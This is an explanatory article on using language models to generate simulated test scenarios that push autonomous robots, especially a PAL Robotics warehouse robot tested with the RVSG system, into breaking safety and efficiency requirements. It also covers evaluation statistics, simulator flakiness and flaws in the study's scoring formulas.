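# Adversarial test-scenario generation for autonomous robots with language models

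## Testing a robot against a stated requirement

Adversarial test-scenario generation tests the software of autonomous robots. A program searches for situations in which a simulated robot breaks a requirement its engineers wrote down in advance, such as keeping clear of people, moving steadily or reaching the goal in time. Earlier programs used random sampling, evolutionary algorithms and other numerical search methods. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups used language models for part of the work, including vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text. They tried this approach on warehouse robots, cars, drones and robot arms.

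Testing a physical robot is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Model-Based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, built a test generator with the Spanish manufacturer PAL Robotics, whose robots share warehouses with people. Running their tests on a physical robot would require someone to walk into its path on cue, and a failed test could injure that person. A simulator avoids this risk and can also stage rare events. Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving*, point out that real-world driving datasets often lack the rare dangerous cases that testers most want. Simulation can also expose failures in robots that steer by neural network. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, note that engineers miss some failures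 when they test the network alone, because only when it drives does each command change what the sensors pick up next.

Tests vary in how much of the robot is real. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) describes three levels: a mathematical model of the controller in a simulated world, the actual control software in a simulated world, and actual hardware connected to a simulation. Running a warehouse robot's navigation software in Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator, is an example of the second.

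### The parts of one test

A test starts from a scenario, which is everything the tester sets for one simulated run: the place, the robot's task, and the objects, people or vehicles around it. Much of this usually stays fixed. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) separates a static configuration from the parameters that a search can vary. In a warehouse, the shelves and the robot's route might be static, while the starting points and walking speeds of two workers vary. *OpenSBT* (2023), a software framework for such tests, gives each parameter a range, and a concrete scenario takes one value from each.

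The system under test is the robot software being evaluated. At each step of a run, the simulator computes what the sensors would register, the software returns a command such as a speed and a steering angle, and the simulator moves the world forward by a short interval, typically a twentieth of a second in driving simulators. The run ends when the robot reaches its goal or time runs out. It produces a log of positions, sensor readings and commands at each step.

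A test oracle turns that log into a pass or fail verdict. The oracle is often a fixed rule, for example that no two bodies may touch, though some recent work uses a language model or VLM instead. A run in which the robot breaks the requirement is a violation.

### From a sentence to a number

"Keep a safe distance from people" does not yet say what to measure. Someone has to decide what distance is safe, between which points to measure it, and how to reduce a whole run to one figure. Suppose the answer is half a metre, from the edge of the robot to the nearest person, at every moment. With d(t) for that distance at time t, the requirement becomes

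margin = (smallest d(t) during the run) − 0.5 m

and the robot violates it when the margin falls below zero. This formula is the objective function, which many authors call a fitness function, and zero is the threshold. A run whose closest approach is 1.3 metres has a margin of 0.8. One at 0.6 metres has a margin of 0.1, and one at 0.4 metres has a margin of −0.1. The threshold puts the first two runs together as passes. The objective function separates them, and a search program needs the separation, since the scenario behind the 0.6-metre run is a much better place to look for trouble. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that unfold over time, yields margins of this kind for more complicated requirements.

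Some requirements are hard to turn into a graded score. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) uses six requirements for a simulated car. It measures five as distances to the lane centre, the vehicle ahead, a pedestrian, fixed objects and the destination. The sixth, obeying traffic rules, gives only a yes or a no. A generator targeting that requirement can't learn from near misses, because a car that almost ran a red light gets the same score as one that stopped well short.

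The way a measurement is summarised over a run also affects whether a test detects a violation. Wu and colleagues scored collision avoidance by the robot's average distance to the nearest object, stability by jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and efficiency by the time taken to reach the goal. Average distance and minimum distance can rank runs in opposite order. A robot that stays three metres from everyone for nineteen seconds and passes someone at 0.2 metres for one second has an average distance of 2.86 metres. A second robot that follows a worker at a steady 0.7 metres has a far worse average, but only the first robot breaks a half-metre rule. A worse score is also not necessarily a violation. If a scenario increases the robot's time to the goal from 21 seconds to 23, the robot fails an efficiency requirement only if the engineers set a limit between those times.

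### The search loop

With a score in hand, finding violations becomes a search problem. A generator proposes a scenario, the simulator runs it, the objective function scores the log, and the generator proposes again. The loop stops when the simulation budget, a fixed number of runs or hours, is spent. If the scores go back to the generator before its next proposal, the set-up is closed loop; if they do not, it is open loop. (The feedback in question passes between one run and the next. The exchange of sensor data and commands inside a run, which driving researchers also call a closed loop, goes on either way.)

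Random sampling is the simplest open-loop method. The tester sets a range for each parameter, and the program draws values from those ranges without using earlier results. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020), which studies people and robots sharing control of a task, ran it alongside two guided searches, with 10,000 scenarios per trial. A trial took about twenty minutes on a 64-core machine, which is possible only when each simulation needs little computation.

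A genetic algorithm uses the results of one batch of scenarios to build the next. It starts with a random batch, scores each scenario, and keeps those that came closest to a violation. It then recombines pairs of these (taking the first worker's path from one scenario and the second worker's from another), changes a few values at random, and scores the new batch. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, includes AmbieGen, an evolutionary scenario generator. The related tool Surrealist evolves increasingly difficult variants of drone tests, and *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) extends it to four-legged robots. Reinforcement learning can change a scenario during the run. In the system that Giamattei and colleagues examined, a learned agent could change the speed of the car in front,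 the pedestrian's position or the fog at each step.

Searching for failures takes many simulations, and a detailed simulator can need minutes for each. A surrogate model reduces the number needed. The tester trains a small, fast model on the completed runs, uses it to predict the scores of many untried scenarios, and simulates only the most promising. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) uses this method on controllers that have learned by trial and error. *SimFusion* (2026) covers a recent related method, multi-fidelity testing, which mixes simulations of different levels of detail. A surrogate's predictions are least reliable in regions with few completed runs, and an undiscovered failure may well lie in one of them.

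### Three jobs for a language model

A language model can be used at three points in this loop. *PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier driving systems, including an example of each.

A language model can write the test scenario, taking the place of a random sampler. ChatScene, for example, produces dangerous traffic situations for the CARLA driving simulator from descriptions in ordinary language. Any advantage over the sampler would come from the model's background knowledge. A sampler picks coordinates for a warehouse worker, while a language model can have the worker lift a box, carry it to a shelf and turn back for another. Wu and colleagues conjecture that vision-language models suit this task because of that knowledge, and they consider such context-dependent behaviour hard to get from traditional search algorithms.

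A language model can steer the search for scenarios, as LLM-attacker does when it adjusts the paths of hostile vehicles in a closed loop. The prompt contains earlier scenarios with their scores, and perhaps the recorded positions, and the model proposes a revision. The model can base this revision on what happened in earlier runs, whereas a genetic algorithm changes numbers at random and relies on selection to keep the better results. For example, if a worker crossed two seconds after the robot had passed, the model can send the worker earlier.

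The third job is to translate the requirement. TARGET converts traffic rules into a small formal language that a program can process. Translation errors are the hardest to notice. A badly written scenario wastes one run, but a mistranslated rule gives wrong verdicts on every run and makes the search collect violations of the wrong requirement.

One system may combine two or three of these jobs, which makes it hard to tell which of them produced a gain over an older method. A more informative comparison removes one ingredient at a time, by running the same model without the requirement in its prompt, or with the requirement but without feedback. Both methods also need the same number of test runs. Suppose a closed-loop generator tries five versions of each scenario and reports the worst for the robot, while its rival draws one scenario at random. If 2% of random scenarios cause a violation,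 the rival finds one 2% of the time, but with five draws it would find at least one 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵), an almost fivefold gain from the extra runs alone.

### Why random search is the minimum comparison

Arcuri and Briand (2011) argue in *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* that any new search algorithm should at least be compared with random search, because otherwise it may have succeeded only because the problem was easy. Their example is an award-winning 2009 paper on repairing software bugs with an evolutionary algorithm, which started with 40 random candidates and evolved them for ten generations. In half of the case study, the algorithm needed 41 evaluations or fewer on average, so in those cases it was typically finding its repair among the random candidates, before evolution had started.

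Robot and vehicle testing adopted the practice of comparing test generators with random generation. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that several studies use random generation as a baseline. *DeepQTest* (2023), which tests driving software by reinforcement learning, describes the comparison as a sanity check that the problem is hard. Wu and colleagues ran random search in a pilot study, found it significantly weaker, then used an unguided version of their own generator as the baseline in the main experiment.

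Random search can also be a stronger baseline than it appears. In 2023 Haq and colleagues reported that MORLOT, a test generator that uses reinforcement learning, beat random search on a simulated car. Giamattei and colleagues repeated the experiment on three routes, running each method twenty times with four hours per run. In the published code they found a setting, at first undocumented, that determined how the program detected collisions. By default, random search got credit for a collision only if the computed distance between two objects reached zero, but in many actual collisions the distance stayed slightly above zero. The other setting also counted collisions detected by the simulator's sensors. On the left-turn route, random search averaged 5.5 violations with the default setting and 15.35 with the other, compared with 16.35 for MORLOT. When collisions were counted the same way for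 both methods, there was no statistically significant difference in how many requirements they broke.

Giamattei and colleagues then redesigned the learned generator to pursue one requirement at a time with a more capable algorithm. This version outperformed random search, so guided search can be worth the extra effort, though the original comparison had not shown this.

### Failure rate, diversity and two statistics

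The failure rate is the share of generated scenarios that end in a violation. If it is 2% for random scenarios and the draws are independent, the first violation takes 1/0.02 = 50 runs on average. A generator that targets the requirement and has a failure rate of 20% would need five. The number of simulations to the first failure is a second measure. It carries the same information as the failure rate when draws are independent, but not when the generator is closed-loop, because the rate may rise as the generator receives feedback.

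The number of runs a random search needs can differ widely from the average. If each run has a 2% chance of finding a failure, half of all searches find one within 35 runs, but 13% still haven't found one after 100. Arcuri and Briand give a hypothetical example of three searches that find their first failure after 24, 2 and 274 tests. The mean is 100, but none of the three searches took close to that many.

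A high failure rate also doesn't mean that the engineers learn much. For example, the 20% generator might find twenty violations in 100 runs, but in all twenty a worker steps out from behind the same shelf and the robot brakes too late. Random search with the same budget finds perhaps two violations, which may have different causes. If they do, the generator has ten times the failure rate but finds half as many distinct defects.

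Scenario diversity is usually measured as the average distance between every pair of scenarios, so the result depends entirely on how distance is defined. Wu and colleagues use three distances. The first is the difference in meaning between two scenario descriptions. The second is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one list of worker tasks into another. The third is the distance between the recorded paths of robot and people after dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two time series to align them as closely as possible. Two scenarios can differ greatly in wording and produce nearly the same movements, so the text measures alone are a poor guide to how varied the failures are. Some search methods build diversity into the search itself. MAP-Elites, one of the guided searches in the 2020 work on shared control, divides possible scenarios into a grid, for instance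 by how far apart two objects stand and how rationally the person acts, and keeps the most damaging scenario it has found for each cell.

Because generators involve chance, comparing them requires several repetitions of each method and a way to judge the difference. The Mann-Whitney U test ranks the results of both methods together and computes a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a ranking at least as lopsided. By convention, a p-value under 0.05 counts as statistically significant. The test doesn't require bell-shaped data, so it suits the skewed results of failure searches, but it doesn't compare means. If a generator always finds a violation on its 42nd run, its mean is better than random search's mean of 50, but random search finds a violation sooner 56% of the time, so random search would come out ahead on the test.

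The Vargha-Delaney effect size, written Â₁₂, measures how large the difference is. It estimates the probability that a result from method A exceeds one from method B, with ties counting half, so 0.5 means no difference and 0.7 means that A comes out higher 70% of the time. With m results from A, n from B, and R₁ the sum of A's positions in the joint ranking,

Â₁₂ = (R₁/m − (m + 1)/2) / n

Suppose method A finds 3, 5 and 8 violations in three repetitions and method B finds 2, 4 and 6. A's results rank second, fourth and sixth, so R₁ is 12 and Â₁₂ is (4 − 2)/3, or about 0.67. Wu and colleagues treat values of at least 0.638, or at most 0.362, as a medium or large effect. But the p-value here is 0.7, and with only three repetitions per method it could not be below 0.1 even if every result from A were higher than every result from B. With enough repetitions, even a trivial difference becomes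 significant, so the p-value and Â₁₂ should be reported together.

Arcuri and Briand recommend thousands of repetitions when the software takes little computing time to run, which is rarely true of robot simulation. In *Handling Noise in Search-Based Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), ten repetitions of each experiment took nearly 180 days of machine time in total.

### When the same scenario ends differently

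The simulator is a second source of randomness. Amini and colleagues show a simulated car that avoids a bicycle in one run and hits it in another run of the same scenario. They call a change in score between repeated runs soft flakiness, and a change in verdict hard flakiness. Across five driving set-ups, 4% to 68% of the generated tests showed notable changes in score, and the rate of changed verdicts ranged from 1% to 74%.

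In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 benchmark scenarios ten times each in the CARLA simulator. The number of violations varied between runs in 96 of them. In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, this happened in 3 of 1,000 scenarios, though the scenarios were simpler and the driving program was different. Nearly all the CARLA runs began to diverge within the first three sensor readings, which suggests that the way the simulator sets up a scenario is a cause. Osikowicz and colleagues also suspect parallel tasks that finish in varying order, rounding errors that grow over time, code that reads the computer's clock instead of simulated time, and the underlying game engine. Mobile robots have the same problem, and for a small rover in Gazebo, Valle and colleagues add two possible causes: fluctuating computation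 time in the neural network that controls it and delays in messages between its software components.

The verdict from a single run of a scenario near the threshold is therefore one sample from a distribution. If the robot violates the requirement in 30% of runs, a tester who runs the scenario once will probably record a pass, while one who runs it five times and keeps the worst result has an 83% chance of recording a violation. Amini and colleagues measured this effect in random search. When they re-ran every candidate and kept the worst score, they identified between 12 and 888 more failures than with single runs, even though they chose scenarios the same way. A generator that uses feedback to revisit similar scenarios can also find more failures because it has more chances to observe one.

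Repeating the whole search shows whether the generator performs well consistently, while repeating one scenario shows whether the failure it found recurs. Wu and colleagues ran selected scenarios thirty times each. Valle and colleagues cut failing tests down to the parts needed to trigger the failure, and the shortened tests often reproduced it more reliably than the originals.

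## RVSG: generating human behaviour to test a warehouse robot

Wu and colleagues built the test generator RVSG with PAL Robotics and presented it in the software engineering in practice track of ICSE 2026, a major conference in the field. RVSG uses a VLM, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to plan the movements of two simulated warehouse workers so that a robot driving among them breaks a given requirement. The robot is PAL's TIAGo OMNI Base, a logistics robot that can drive in any direction, including sideways, and has two laser scanners with an unobstructed 360-degree view.

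### Why only the people change

The robot's navigation software has two planners. A global planner works out a route to the destination, and a local planner adjusts that route when something moves into the robot's path. Engineers can map the shelves of a warehouse before the robot arrives, but they can't know what the people there will do, so the local planner has to respond to them as the robot encounters them.

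RVSG therefore keeps the building and the robot's route fixed and varies the two workers. The building is a public simulation of a small Amazon warehouse. Wu and colleagues worked with PAL to choose five routes through it. One runs mostly across open floor, and another passes very close to boxes.

Because everything else stays the same, a difference in score between two runs on one route must come from the workers or from randomness in the simulator. But RVSG can't find failures with other causes, such as a pallet left in an aisle or a faulty scanner. This matters most for PAL's stability requirement, under which the robot must not lose control "due to external forces or loads". RVSG changes neither the floor nor the load, so it can only test stability indirectly, by having workers make the robot brake or swerve.

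### Describing the warehouse to the model

RVSG starts with a top-down image of the simulated warehouse. An engineer draws boxes around its areas and names them, for example "packing area" or "shelf B". Wu and colleagues recommend doing this by hand rather than with software, because it is more precise and only has to be done once per building. The same labelled map can be reused for other robots and for retesting after a software update.

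RVSG next lays a grid of evenly spaced points over the map, with letters for rows and numbers for columns, so "E15" is the label for one spot on the floor. It leaves out points that fall on shelves or other obstacles. The model can then describe a walk as a list of grid points instead of estimating coordinates from an image.

The model studies both pictures over several turns of conversation. It first analyses the layout from the labelled map, then receives the grid and works out how the areas connect, and finally summarises both in JSON, a text format that programs can read. A person reviews this summary before RVSG uses it. The summary goes into the prompt for every later scenario, so an error could affect all of them. For example, if it describes a passage where there is a wall, the model may repeatedly send workers through that wall.

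### From a requirement to two workers

RVSG uses five of its seven prompt templates in the first conversation about a scenario. An invented example shows what each contributes. Suppose the robot must drive from the loading bay to the packing area through an aisle between two rows of shelves, and the requirement is to keep a safe distance from other objects.

The first prompt contains the description of the warehouse, the robot's route and the requirement. The model then generates a scenario in ordinary language, in which two workers are restocking the shelves before the afternoon deliveries. In the next turn, it gives each worker a job. Worker 1 carries boxes from a pallet in the loading bay to shelf B, and Worker 2 takes parcels from shelf B to the packing area.

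The model then turns these jobs into paths along the grid. Worker 1 might walk through D4, D7, F7 and F11. A fourth prompt has the model check that the jobs fit the description and that a person could walk the paths. If the line from D7 to F7 crosses a shelf, the model should reroute the worker round the end of the row. The last prompt has the model output the jobs and paths as JSON, which a decoder turns into two simulated people.

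The model has to choose a job first and then base the path on it, whereas a genetic algorithm would set the workers' positions directly. The first prompt already includes the requirement, so the model can try to cause a violation even before the first simulation. How well this will work is still uncertain, because the workers' movements in the simulator depend on more than the list of grid points.

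### How the simulated workers move

HuNavSim controls the people once the simulation starts. Pérez-Higueras, Otero and colleagues (2023) released it as open-source software for testing robots that share space with people. At each step, HuNavSim receives the people's current state, works out where each person should go next and returns the new positions to Gazebo.

It decides what a person is doing with a behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions that the program works through repeatedly during the run. A simple tree might make a worker stop if the robot is in view and otherwise walk on towards the next waypoint. Pérez-Higueras and colleagues supply six ready-made reactions to a robot:

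- A regular person treats the robot as another pedestrian.
- An impassive person treats it as an obstacle.
- A surprised person stops and looks at it.
- A curious person walks up to it slowly and loses interest after 30 seconds.
- A scared person slows down and keeps well away.
- A threatening person steps in front of it and tries to block its path, for 40 seconds by default.

The walking itself follows the social force model, which Helbing and Molnár (1995) introduced in *Social Force Model for Pedestrian Dynamics*. It treats a pedestrian's acceleration as a sum of influences:

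acceleration = (v₀e − v)/τ + Σ(repulsion from people) + Σ(repulsion from obstacles)

Here v is the person's current velocity, v₀ the speed they want to walk at, e the direction of their next waypoint, and τ the time they take to get back to that speed. If a worker is standing still, wants to walk at 1.3 metres per second and has a τ of half a second, they accelerate towards the waypoint at 2.6 metres per second squared. Repulsion usually falls off exponentially with distance. If it shrinks to 37% with every additional 0.3 metres, someone 0.9 metres further away has 5% of the effect. *Self-Organization Phenomena in Pedestrian Crowds* explains the forces as a person's own motivation to speed up or slow down, rather than physical pushes. According to the review *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007), the model became influential because it calculates forces between individuals and so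 gives more quantitative predictions than models that move people from cell to cell on a grid.

A regular worker therefore helps the robot avoid a collision. If the model plans a path for the worker straight at the robot, repulsion bends that path as they approach each other. To break a distance requirement, the model has to find a place or moment where the worker and the robot come too close even when both try to avoid each other, perhaps in a narrow aisle or at a blind corner.

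A generator that could choose to make a simulated person threaten the robot would break almost any distance rule without revealing much about the robot. Pérez-Higueras and colleagues ran three navigation planners in a room with a regular, a curious and a threatening person. With all three planners, the regular person stayed at least about a metre from the robot. The threatening person came within 0.15 to 0.21 metres and spent 45% to 58% of the run inside the robot's closest distance band, which the software calls intimate space. RVSG's model supplies jobs and paths, so it has to bring the workers near the robot in the course of their work.

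The robot encounters only part of the behaviour that the model describes. HuNavSim determines a person's position and the direction they face, and adds a stock animation for the body. Pérez-Higueras and colleagues say that very realistic body movement was beyond the scope of their work. If the model describes a worker lifting a heavy box, the robot encounters a body that moves through certain points at certain times. This probably matters less for a robot that navigates by laser scanner than for one that interprets camera images.

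### Feedback on one scenario

After a run, RVSG calculates the objective function from the log and sends the model a new prompt with the map images, the conversation so far and feedback that includes the score. The model has to propose new jobs and paths for the same scenario description. It checks them and converts them to JSON as before, and the simulator runs the result. Wu and colleagues stop after four revisions, a number they chose in a pilot study. Each scenario therefore has five configurations, the original and four revisions, and RVSG keeps the one with the worst score for the robot.

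In the restocking example, suppose the score is the robot's average distance to the nearest object, and lower is worse. The first run gives 3.1 metres, because Worker 1 has left the aisle before the robot gets there. The model sends Worker 1 on a longer trip first, so that the worker and the robot meet in the aisle, and the average falls to 2.2. Next, it puts both workers in the aisle at once, but the robot waits at the entrance until they have gone, and the average rises to 2.6. In the third revision, Worker 1 leaves the shelf just as the robot passes and walks beside it to the packing area, and the average drops to 1.4. The last revision gives 1.7, so RVSG keeps the third.

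The third revision scores best because the score is an average, so a long walk beside the robot counts for more than a brief close pass. Using the smallest distance as the score would do more to steer the model towards a sudden encounter at the end of the aisle.

The loop can also make the workers behave less like ordinary workers. The model revises the plan to make the score worse, and a worker who hovers around the robot does that better than one who gets on with the job. The scenario description limits this because it stays fixed and the model has to check again that the jobs fit it. But the same model has just written the plan it is checking, and the instruction to break the requirement is still there earlier in the conversation.

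### Memory across scenarios

Once the five configurations are finished, RVSG stores the scenario description, the best configuration and its score. Feedback alone would keep it on the same scenario, so it starts the next one with a different version of the first prompt, which lists these details for all earlier scenarios and asks for a scenario unlike them. The remaining prompts stay the same.

In the example, the model would receive the result that restocking in the aisle had brought the average down to 1.4 metres. It might then have one worker count stock along the far wall while the other fetches missing items from the loading bay. That scenario goes through its own four revisions and is added to the memory, and the third scenario has to differ from both. Wu and colleagues stop at ten scenarios with five configurations each, which makes fifty simulated runs for one requirement on one route.

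The stored scores can reduce variety. They show the model which situations caused the robot the most difficulty, so the model may place workers in the same corner of the warehouse again and change only the reason they are there. The prompt requires only a different description, which doesn't guarantee different movements.

### Generators that aim for plausible encounters

Other researchers have used language models to decide what HuNavSim's people do, without trying to make the robot fail. They study social navigation, or how a robot can move among people in ways those people find acceptable. *SocRATES* (Marpally, Goyal and Soh, 2024) presents a system that resembles RVSG in many respects and uses the same small warehouse as one of its maps. A user describes the setting and the robot's task, and can add a rough idea of what should happen. GPT-4o expands this into a full scenario, with a path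 and a behaviour for each person. It also writes down how the robot should behave, as a standard for judging the run.

SocRATES aims for a scenario that unfolds as the user intended. If the user wants the robot to meet someone at a blind corner, the scenario succeeds if they meet there, even if the robot handles the encounter perfectly. A program tracks the robot during the run and times the pedestrians' movements so that they reach the meeting point when it does. RVSG relies on the model to choose paths that produce the right timing, and on feedback when the first attempt misses.

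The two systems also check paths differently. SocRATES represents a building as a network of points, connecting two points if a person can walk directly between them. A program can then detect any path that jumps between unconnected points and prompt the model to correct it. *Towards Automated Scenario Testing of Social Navigation Algorithms* (Marpally, Goyal and Soh) describes an earlier version, in which the model got three attempts before the program restarted the conversation. RVSG relies on the VLM to detect such mistakes, and the VLM can miss one that a program would always catch.

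SocRATES gives its model more control over how people react by having it write a behaviour tree for each person. In the earlier version's blind-corner scenario, the tree makes a worker stop whenever the robot blocks the way within half a metre, and walk normally otherwise. Marpally and colleagues also added gestures, so a person can wait until the robot signals "excuse me" before stepping aside. This freedom produces errors. Marpally and colleagues checked the later system's scenarios by hand and counted one as usable if it ran in the simulator, suited its setting and matched the user's rough idea, if there was one. Of 100 scenarios based on a rough idea, 73% were usable, compared with 55% of 40 that the model invented without one. Most of the failures came from faulty behaviour trees or from paths that were too short or wrong for the story. With a simpler system that lacked the detailed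 prompts and error handling, only 30% and 10% were usable.

These figures are for the model's first valid answer. In normal use, a person can accept a path, reject it or ask for a change in plain words, and this feedback fixed the faulty paths. Marpally and colleagues still had to edit one warehouse scenario by hand because the workers stood in an unrealistic group and reacted too early. They then showed videos of three navigation programs to 40 online participants per scenario. Participants rated one program higher in an office corridor and another higher in the warehouse. The study measured how people perceived the robot, but not whether the simulated people behaved like real ones.

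*GROVE* (Nguyen, Shcherbyna and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the people. Its system turns a text prompt into a simulated crowd, such as seven people lining up at a hospital reception. A language model picks the relevant rooms and writes behaviour trees, using a search tool to look up the specifications of the building blocks it needs. The system has settings for everyday activity, queues and evacuations.

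Nguyen and colleagues built GROVE on HuNavSim 2.0, a later version of the software RVSG uses, and they criticise how its simulated people navigate. The behaviour tree passes a destination to the social force model, which pulls the person straight towards it, even if there are obstacles in the way. Repulsion from walls and attraction to the destination can also cancel each other out, and the model has no hard rule against walking into a wall. When Nguyen and colleagues left this uncorrected, people often hit walls. They therefore added Theta*, a conventional route planner that calculates a path around the fixed obstacles and inserts waypoints into the tree. RVSG's grid points serve a similar purpose, since a worker walks from one nearby point to the next. But the VLM chooses those points by reading a map, so workers could still walk into obstacles if it misreads the map.

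To assess realism, Nguyen and colleagues gave GPT-5 the prompt, a labelled floor plan and screenshots, and had it score each scene from 0 to 10. They compared GROVE with their own reimplementations of two earlier crowd generators:

| Setting | Match to the prompt: GROVE / better rival | Plausibility: GROVE / better rival | Visual realism: GROVE / better rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday activity | 6.29 / 4.17 | 7.71 / 7.17 | 5.71 / 5.50 |
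| Queue | 6.86 / 2.83 | 7.43 / 7.17 | 5.57 / 5.17 |
| Evacuation | 4.50 / 2.71 | 6.67 / 5.71 | 4.83 / 4.86 |

GROVE's clearest advantage is in following the prompt. Its lead in plausibility is small except in the evacuation, and visual realism is nearly the same for all three systems. The evidence is also thin, with three scenarios per setting and 64 screenshots in total. Screenshots are a poor way to judge how people walk, because a person who freezes or jerks from side to side can look normal in each one. Nguyen and colleagues justify using a VLM as judge by citing earlier research in which VLM scores agreed well with human scores, but that research was about furnished rooms, not moving people.

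Wu and colleagues list realism among the benefits of RVSG, arguing that the VLM gives people sensible jobs and HuNavSim gives them sensible movements. But their measurements cover the robot's performance and the variety of the scenarios, not realism. None of the three projects compared its simulated people with recordings of real people around a robot.

The gap is more serious for RVSG than for the other two. An odd pedestrian in GROVE spoils only one scene, but RVSG's search favours whatever makes the robot perform worst. If odd human behaviour does that, it will be over-represented among the scenarios RVSG keeps. Engineers would then have good reason to dismiss those failures, since no real worker would have caused them.

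### Human review and PAL's plans for the tool

For this reason, RVSG still needs people at several points. Someone labels the map and corrects the description of the warehouse. In their experiment, Wu and colleagues also read a sample of the model's other answers. PAL's engineers told them RVSG saves a lot of manual work, but that an expert should still take a quick look at the scenarios to make sure the model hasn't invented anything impossible.

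PAL wants to use RVSG on robots that change their own behaviour when conditions change. It is a partner in RoboSAPIENS, a European research project on such robots, and is building a control loop called MAPLE-K (monitor, analyse, plan, legitimate, execute, knowledge) into its machines. If a group of workers blocks an aisle, for example, the robot detects them, determines that it can't continue and plans a detour. The "legitimate" step checks that the detour is safe before the robot sets off. All the steps use a shared store of knowledge.

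RVSG's scenarios could help with three parts of this loop. Difficult encounters force the robot to adapt, which tests whether the planning step produces a sensible response and whether the safety check blocks a dangerous one. The worst scenarios can also go into the knowledge store, for use in developing later versions. This was still a plan when Wu and colleagues wrote their paper. They tested the robot with its ordinary navigation software, so their results do not show how well RVSG would test the loop.

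Members of the same collaboration have since studied whether a VLM could detect danger while a robot is working. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) gave three open models recordings from three robots, one of them a TIAGo that PAL had filmed in its own setting. The models had to label each of 34,912 moments as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Qwen was the most accurate overall, but InternVL gave better early warnings in several configurations. The study used only recordings, so no robot braked or changed course in response to a warning.

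## What the warehouse experiment measured and found

Wu and colleagues tested the TIAGo robot against three of PAL's requirements (collision avoidance, stability and efficiency) on each of the five warehouse routes. They used GPT-4.1, then OpenAI's newest GPT model, with its default settings. RVSG generated ten scenarios for each combination of route and requirement, with five configurations per scenario, for a total of 750 simulated runs. The baseline was a version of RVSG without feedback or memory. Wu and colleagues conclude that RVSG is more effective than the baseline at generating scenarios in which the robot violates the requirements. That conclusion depends heavily on how they scored each run, because PAL's requirements contain no numbers.

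### How an average can hide a collision

PAL requires the robot to keep a safe distance from other objects. The score for this requirement is the average distance to the nearest object:

distance score = (d(1) + d(2) + … + d(T)) / T

Here d(t) is the distance from the robot to the nearest object at time step t, and T is the number of steps in the run. A lower score is worse for the robot.

Suppose a run has five steps, and the nearest object is 3, 3, 0, 3 and 3 metres away. The robot hits something at the third step, but the run scores 2.4 metres. In another run, the robot stays exactly one metre from a worker throughout, touches nothing, and scores 1.0. If these were two configurations of the same scenario, RVSG would keep the harmless one and discard the one with the collision.

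The score can also fall because the robot behaves well. Suppose the nearest object is always 3 metres away on a 20-second trip. If a worker then blocks the aisle and the robot stops a metre short, adding a ten-second wait to the trip, the average drops to 2.3 metres, even though stopping was the safe response.

It is also unclear which objects the score covers. The formula includes every object in the environment, but the results look more like distances to people. In the baseline runs, the score averaged 3.4 metres on Route 4, which passes close to shelves and boxes, and 3.0 metres on Route 1, which crosses mostly open floor. If the score had included the distance to the nearest shelf, Route 4 would probably have had the lower average.

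HuNavSim, which moves the simulated workers, already offered alternatives. Pérez-Higueras and colleagues built in measures such as the smallest distance to any person during the run and the percentage of time the robot spends in someone's intimate space. *HuNavSim 2.0* (Escudero-Jiménez, Pérez-Higueras and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that also lets testers choose when measurement starts and stops. A close pass would affect the average more if testers measured only the encounter, though the average could still hide a brief contact.

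### A jerk formula that cancels itself out

Wu and colleagues score the stability requirement, that the robot must not lose control, by jerk, and count a higher value as worse. With a(i) for the acceleration at step i and Δt for the time between steps, their paper gives

jerk score = [(a(2) − a(1)) + (a(3) − a(2)) + … + (a(T) − a(T−1))] / ((T − 1)Δt)

Each difference keeps its sign, so all the intermediate accelerations cancel:

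jerk score = (a(T) − a(1)) / ((T − 1)Δt)

This is the last acceleration minus the first, divided by the length of the run. What the robot does in between affects the score only if it changes the length of the run. A robot whose acceleration is 0, 2, −2, 2 and 0 metres per second squared, at one-second intervals, lurches back and forth but scores zero. Another speeds up gently, with accelerations of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and scores 0.1, which counts as worse under this measure. Averaging the absolute size of each change would give 3.0 for the lurching robot and 0.1 for the gentle one.

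The code that produced the reported jerk results probably uses absolute values, which the printed formula leaves out. HuNavSim measures jerk in metres per second cubed, and the baseline averaged 0.98 on Route 1, where a trip took about 20.4 seconds. For the printed formula to give that value, the robot's acceleration would have to differ by 20 metres per second squared between the start and the end of the trip. That is about twice the acceleration of a falling object, and implausible for a warehouse robot. The jerk results make sense only if the code does use absolute values.

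Even a correct jerk score doesn't show whether a robot lost control. Jerk is high when a robot brakes hard because a worker steps out, which may have prevented an injury, and low when a robot has lost control and is sliding slowly across a wet floor.

### Time to the goal, and the missing limits

The efficiency score is the time the robot takes from setting off to reaching its goal. Of the three formulas, it matches its requirement most closely. But it gives no value for a run in which the robot never arrives, which would be the worst failure. The requirement is also to minimise delays "while maintaining safety and stability", so a robot that waits for someone to pass can take longer and still comply. Wu and colleagues noticed a similar problem with a secondary measure, the number of seconds the robot stands still. When they replayed scenarios, they found that some of the longer stops were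 appropriate pauses.

None of the three scores has a pass/fail limit, so the experiment can show that RVSG made a score worse, but not how many runs broke a requirement. Only the collision count, another secondary measure, records clear failures.

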